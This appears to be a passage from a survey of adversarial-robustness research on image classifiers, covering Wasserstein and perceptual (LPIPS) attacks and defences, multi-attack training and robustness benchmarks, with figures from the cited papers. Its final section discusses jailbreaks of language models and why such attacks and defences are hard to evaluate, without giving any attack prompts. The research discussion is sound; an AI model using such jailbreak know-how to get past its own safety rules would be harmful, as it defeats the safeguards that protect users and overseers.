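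Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*, found a loophole in the definition of Wasserstein distance between images. The definition rescales every image to the same total brightness, so dimming a picture adds no distance. When they divided every pixel value in the MNIST test images by 30, the distance stayed at 0, but the defended model misclassified 86% of the digits. They closed the loophole by requiring the total brightness to stay the same, but a ball of any radius now excludes even a slight brightening of the whole picture.

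The original Wasserstein attack was also weak, often using less than half of the distance it was allowed. *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (2020) found that its approximate projection was sometimes too crude. Hu and colleagues took larger steps and used the full gradient instead of only its sign. At a radius of about 0.26 on MNIST, these changes reduced the defended model's accuracy under attack from 91% to 8%. At the corresponding setting on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 81% to 9%. Retraining with the stronger attack raised accuracy against it to 67% on MNIST and 43% on CIFAR-10.

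A main reason for using the Wasserstein distance was that it treats shifts, rotations and blurring as fairly small changes. Hu and colleagues therefore tested whether their retrained models handled these changes better than ordinary models did:

| Fixed change | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, Wasserstein-trained | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, Wasserstein-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | 92.8% | 94.8% | 84.4% |
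| Shift by 20% of the width | 48.3% | 49.3% | 93.6% | 81.7% |
| Rotation by 20° | 91.9% | 79.1% | 64.1% | 70.6% |
| Mild blur | 98.6% | 88.0% | 35.1% | 69.5% |

The training helped substantially only with blur on CIFAR-10. Hu and colleagues thought the defended radius was still too small and the ball contained too many irregular movements of brightness that no camera or lens would produce. They suggested allowing only smooth movements, with neighbouring pixels moving in similar directions. Xiao and colleagues had already built a similar preference into their deformation attack, but Hu and colleagues found it difficult to add to the Wasserstein optimisation.

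The Wasserstein distance accounts for where the changed pixels are, which addresses the objection that Lp norms don't account for this. Gilmer and colleagues' objection about real attackers still applies, because the attacker still receives a random image and may change it only a little.

### Distances computed by a network

In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi used LPIPS to limit the attack. To compute it, one feeds an image to a network and records the activations at several layers. At each position in a layer, the activations across all channels are scaled to length 1, and the whole layer is then divided by the square root of its number of positions. Joining the layers gives one long vector, φ(x), and the distance between two images is

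$$d(x,x')=\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2.$$

The original LPIPS also gives each channel a weight learned from human judgements. Laidlaw and colleagues left out these weights because the distance matches human judgements well without them.

Their defence, perceptual adversarial training, has the same objective as ordinary adversarial training, with d(x, x̃) ≤ ε in place of the norm limit. For each training image x with label y, an attack looks for an image x̃ that maximises

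$$\max_{i\ne y}\big(z_i(\tilde x)-z_y(\tilde x)\big)-\lambda\max\big(0,\;d(x,\tilde x)-\varepsilon\big),$$

where z_i is the classifier's logit for class i. The first term grows as a wrong label overtakes the correct one. The second is zero inside the limit and becomes a penalty outside it. The algorithm then adjusts the classifier to lower its loss on x̃. To save time, the attack used in training skips the final step that would return x̃ to the ball, so some training images end up slightly outside it.

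Laidlaw and colleagues tested the defence on 100 ImageNet classes with five attacks not used in its training: L∞ and L2 perturbations, Xiao and colleagues' deformations, a recolouring attack, and an attack that changes the frequencies stored in JPEG files. They limited the strength of each attack so that people noticed all five about equally often. An image counts towards the "all five" column only if the model withstood every attack on it.

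| Training | Unaltered | L∞ | Deformation | Recolouring | All five | Perceptual attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Against L∞ | 81.7% | 55.7% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Against L2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| Perceptual | 72.6% | 45.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% | 2.4% |

Perceptual training worked better against the combined attacks because equally visible changes have similar LPIPS distances but very different Lp distances. An L∞ or L2 ball large enough to include the deformations would also include changes too large for a network to learn to resist.

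Reaching 32.5% accuracy lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 16.5 points. By Goodfellow's break-even formula, the defence is worth using only if attackers supply more than about 34% of inputs and always choose the most harmful of the five attacks. On CIFAR-10, the best perceptually trained network scored 28.7% at the usual L∞ limit of 8/255, while ordinary adversarial training scored 49.0%. A leaderboard based on accuracy under L∞ attacks would therefore place this more general defence well below ordinary adversarial training.

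As the last column of the table shows, the perceptually trained network kept only 2.4% accuracy when Laidlaw and colleagues ran their strongest attack inside the LPIPS ball. This is a more basic weakness, since the training gave useful protection against five narrower attacks but almost none against the full set of changes it was designed to resist.

The table comes from a version in which the classifier's own activations defined the distance during training. The ball therefore changes with the classifier, and a network could in principle lower its loss by making harmful images count as distant. Laidlaw and colleagues avoided this in their tests by measuring LPIPS with a separate, fixed network, AlexNet, but AlexNet also has blind spots of the kind *E-LPIPS* reports. The results for the five other attacks are more convincing because no network defines their limits, although the target network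 does help to choose the images.

Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, replaced the test attacks with a proof. Their classifier stores learned examples of each class, called prototypes, and gives an image the label of the nearest one. If the nearest prototype of the correct class is at distance d_right and the nearest prototype of any other class is at distance d_wrong, the closest error is at least

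$$\frac{d_{\text{wrong}}-d_{\text{right}}}{2}$$

away. This follows from the triangle inequality: moving the image by r can raise one distance by at most r and lower the other by at most r. If the two distances are 0.9 and 0.5, no change smaller than 0.2 can alter the label.

With LPIPS as the distance, they proved a higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 than Laidlaw and colleagues had measured under attack, and their accuracy on unaltered images was also higher. Their method resembles the hypothetical nearest-example classifier in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, but it uses an imperfect distance. The proof rules out errors only within a certain distance computed with AlexNet, which may not match people's judgments of which images are close.

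### Training against several kinds of attack

A defender who doesn't want to rely on any single distance can train on several kinds of attack at once. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) compares two ways of doing this. The "average" method attacks each training image once with each kind of attack and trains on all the results. The "max" method generates the same attacked images but trains only on the one with the highest loss, which matches an attacker who picks the most harmful kind of change for each image.

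They first proved that a trade-off can be unavoidable, using an artificial task with two classes, +1 and −1. One strong feature usually equals the class. Each of d weak features is random, with a standard deviation of 1 and a small mean, η, in the direction of the class. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.02, their sum has a mean of 200 in the direction of the correct class and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is correct about 97.7% of the time.

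An L∞ attacker can move every weak feature by 0.04, which shifts their sum by 400 and makes it favour the wrong class. A classifier can resist this attack by relying on the strong feature, which barely moves. But an L1 attacker with a limit of 2 can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1, though it can shift the sum of the weak features by at most 2, far too little to reverse it. Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier can average more than 50% accuracy across the two attacks, which is what guessing would achieve. They proved nearly the same result for L∞ perturbations combined with rotations and shifts, which can move the strong feature away from the position the classifier relies on.

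The trade-off also appeared on real images, though it was less extreme. In the table below, the "no trade-off" column gives the lower accuracy of two models, each trained and tested on only one of the attacks. The last column gives the max-trained model's accuracy against an attacker who could combine the two kinds of change.

| Dataset and attacks | Trained on L∞ only | Max training on both | No trade-off | Combined changes |
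|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L∞ with rotations and shifts | 0.2% | 83.8% | 91.4% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ with L1 | 16.4% | 61.1% | 66.2% | 58.0% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ with rotations and shifts | 8.7% | 65.7% | 71.0% | 56.0% |

Training on both attacks worked much better than training on one, though the resulting model scored about 5 to 8 points lower than a separate specialist model for each attack. It classified most images correctly under either both kinds of attack or neither.

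The combined attack is more worrying because a defender who anticipates each type of change can still be unprepared for a mixture of them. The attack stays within a total budget, so an attacker who uses 40% of the allowed rotation, for example, can use only 60% of the allowed L∞ change. Combining two Lp perturbations made little difference, but mixing L∞ changes with rotations lowered accuracy by a further 21 points on MNIST and 10 on CIFAR-10.

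Training on L∞, L1 and L2 perturbations together failed on MNIST, reaching only about 50% robust accuracy. Like the model of Mądry and colleagues, the network learned to cancel small L∞ changes with a threshold. An L1 or L2 attacker can push a few pixels past the threshold, but the gradient below it is zero, so it doesn't show a gradient-based attack which pixels to change. The network therefore looked robust during training, but attacks that don't use gradients later broke it.

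Training time is another obstacle, because it grows in proportion to the number of attacks. On CIFAR-10, Laidlaw and colleagues trained a network on four attacks with the max method, and it reached 21.4% accuracy against all four. Their best perceptually trained network reached 27.8% in a quarter of the training time, without having seen any of the four attacks, but its accuracy on unaltered images was lower (71.6%, compared with 84.0%).

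Multi-attack training addresses the criticism that defenders prepare for only one norm. But defenders still have to select the attacks in advance, and each of those attacks alters an image that the attacker didn't choose.

### Attacks held back for the test

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, turned the idea of held-out transformations into a benchmark, ImageNet-UA. They gave the example of online advertisers, who alter the pixels of their adverts to get past ad blockers trained on earlier adverts. A defender in that position needs to know how well a model will handle changes that were not in its training data.

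The benchmark has six attacks. Two are versions of existing ones, an L1 attack and an elastic deformation. The other four are new:

- The JPEG attack changes the frequencies that a compressed image file stores.
- The fog attack adjusts the settings of a program that draws realistic fog.
- The snow attack chooses the brightness and direction of snowflakes at random positions.
- The Gabor attack covers the image with a striped, wavy texture and adjusts properties such as the direction of the stripes.

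These attacks search for harmful settings, whereas Gilmer and colleagues proposed drawing them at random. Random fog and snow had little effect on the classifiers, but the optimised versions caused confident errors, although the optimised snow was lighter than the random snow.

A fair comparison also needs a range of strengths, because a model can look robust when an attack is weak and fail when it is stronger. Kang and colleagues ran each attack A at six strengths, ε₁ to ε₆, and compared the model's accuracy with the best accuracy they could reach by training on that very attack:

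$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}.$$

ATA is the accuracy of the specially trained model. A score of 100 means that a model which has never met the attack does as well as one trained for it. The overall score, mUAR, is the average over the six attacks. The following results are for 100 ImageNet classes, with training limits on the 0–255 scale:

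| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Score against L∞ | Score against the six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L∞, limit 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞, limit 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L∞, limit 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, limit 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Kang and colleagues found that training against small changes also helped against other attacks. Even the worst of these defended models scored more than twice as high as the ordinary one. But raising the L∞ limit from 4 to 16 improved the L∞ score by 17 points and reduced the score against unforeseen attacks by about 5. This tradeoff is the strongest evidence in their paper against using L∞ robustness as a general measure of security.

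A model with a respectable mUAR may still be easy to fool, because mUAR is an average and an attacker who can choose among fog, snow and deformation will use whichever works best. Laidlaw and colleagues' "all five" column is stricter in this respect. Publishing the six attacks also makes them foreseeable. Kang and colleagues asked researchers not to train on them, but a real attacker has no reason to use only those six.

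Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues later replaced the benchmark with a larger one under the same name. *Evaluating Robustness to Unforeseen Adversarial Attacks* describes its eighteen new attacks and reports a range of defence strategies that improve robustness to attacks outside the training set. Having more attacks makes it harder to do well by luck or by preparing for one kind of distortion, but the attacks still start from a given photograph.

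In his 2022 essay, Borji made the related proposal of plotting accuracy against the strength of a change, from invisible to severe, rather than reporting it at a single ε. Psychologists plot such curves when they test human vision. Borji would plot them for blur, rotation, shadow and other changes as well as for adversarial ones. The curves would show where a model starts to fail and whether people fail there too, but the proposal includes no rule for combining them into one ranking.

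### Corruptions and naturally difficult photographs

A test of safety against ordinary errors doesn't need an attacker. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) created the ImageNet-C benchmark by applying 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. They divide a model's errors on each corruption by AlexNet's errors on the same corruption, so that harder corruptions don't dominate the average. The benchmark uses the same images for every model, so the test takes little compute and is easy to repeat.

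Like robustness to attacks, robustness to corruption depends on the type. Tramèr and Boneh noted that no classifier in the studies of the time was best on every corruption. Laidlaw and colleagues found that classifiers did better on corrupted images after perceptual training than after adversarial training against Lp norms.

For *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) instead gathered unmodified photographs of 200 ImageNet classes from the internet and removed those that a ResNet-50 classified correctly. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-A, contains 7,500 photographs and is a form of the test set attack described by Gilmer and colleagues. DenseNet-121, another network of the time, classified only about 2% of the photographs correctly, so the errors carried over from one network to another without any perturbation.

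ImageNet-A has no norm bound ε, and its labels don't have to be copied from other images, because people can see what each photograph shows. But it is a fixed collection of photographs that one network misclassified, and later networks make different mistakes. In 2021, OpenAI's CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned images, scored 77.1% on ImageNet-A. This was real progress on hard photographs, but it didn't show that an attacker would have trouble finding new photographs that CLIP misclassifies. Measuring that would require repeating the search against each new model, which the 2018 contest would have paid attackers to do.

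### Benchmark practice in 2026

Robustness is still usually tested within a norm ball. RobustBench ranks models by robust accuracy under L∞ and L2 limits, with a separate ranking for common corruptions. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) describe norm-bounded evaluation as typical and say it makes results comparable. They cite the 2018 criticism of the norm ball as a security model and the Wasserstein, LPIPS and unforeseen-attack alternatives, but their own attacks stay within norm limits, and they use LPIPS only as a supporting measurement.

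Their results show how much a single norm leaves open, even for researchers who accept norms. An L1 limit of B controls the total change but not how the attacker spreads it over the image. They added a cap, c, on the change to any one value:

$$\|\delta\|_1\le B,\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty\le c.$$

They ran three L1 attacks on ordinary classifiers for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, in 18 combinations of attack, model and dataset. In every combination, the attack kept at least 95% of its success when the change to any value was capped at 32/255 or less. The largest change to any value fell by a median of 80%. These results show that L1 attacks don't need the large changes to a few pixels that they usually make. Adversarially trained models varied much more, so no single cap would suit every test.

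When Shirian and colleagues ran the uncapped attack and cut off the excess afterwards, its success rate was up to 88 points lower than when they applied the cap from the start. A careless tester could mistake that difference for robustness. In one case, tightening the cap on an ImageNet model raised the success rate from 63.5% to 67.25%. The tighter cap allowed no new changes, so the uncapped search must have missed some successful attacks.

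Results outside the norm ball are harder to compare. Laidlaw and colleagues' 32.5% is the share of images that survived five particular attacks, while Kang and colleagues' best score of 50.7 is an average relative to specially trained models. The papers used different attacks and strengths, so the two numbers cannot be converted into each other. Both are far below what the same networks achieve on unaltered photographs. The L∞ record on CIFAR-10, 75.28%, is higher and easier to interpret, but it measures robustness to only one kind of change.

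### Attacks on language models

Research on attacks has moved from image classifiers to language models, where the attacker can usually type anything. This is much closer to the action spaces that Gilmer and colleagues wanted researchers to study. Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr (2025) argued in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that the change has made scientific progress harder.

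Anyone can check whether a norm-bounded attack succeeded, but there is no such test for a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a language model to break its safety rules. People may disagree about whether an answer is harmful, and about whether a vague or inaccurate answer to a harmful question counts as a success. Researchers often use another language model to judge the answers, which is again circular because one network is being used to evaluate another.

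Defending is also harder, because the attacker has no starting point to stay close to and the defender can't list the inputs that need protection. Defences are harder to evaluate too. Text consists of separate words and symbols, so an attacker can't nudge a prompt slightly along a gradient as they can a pixel, and automated attacks can miss prompts that people find by hand. A defence that survives an automated attack may therefore still be weak. Companies also change their models without publishing the details, which makes experiments difficult to repeat.

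Rando and colleagues were pessimistic partly because a decade of work on a small, precisely defined problem with images had brought slow progress and many broken defences. They warned that another decade of work on more loosely defined problems might produce little measurable progress.
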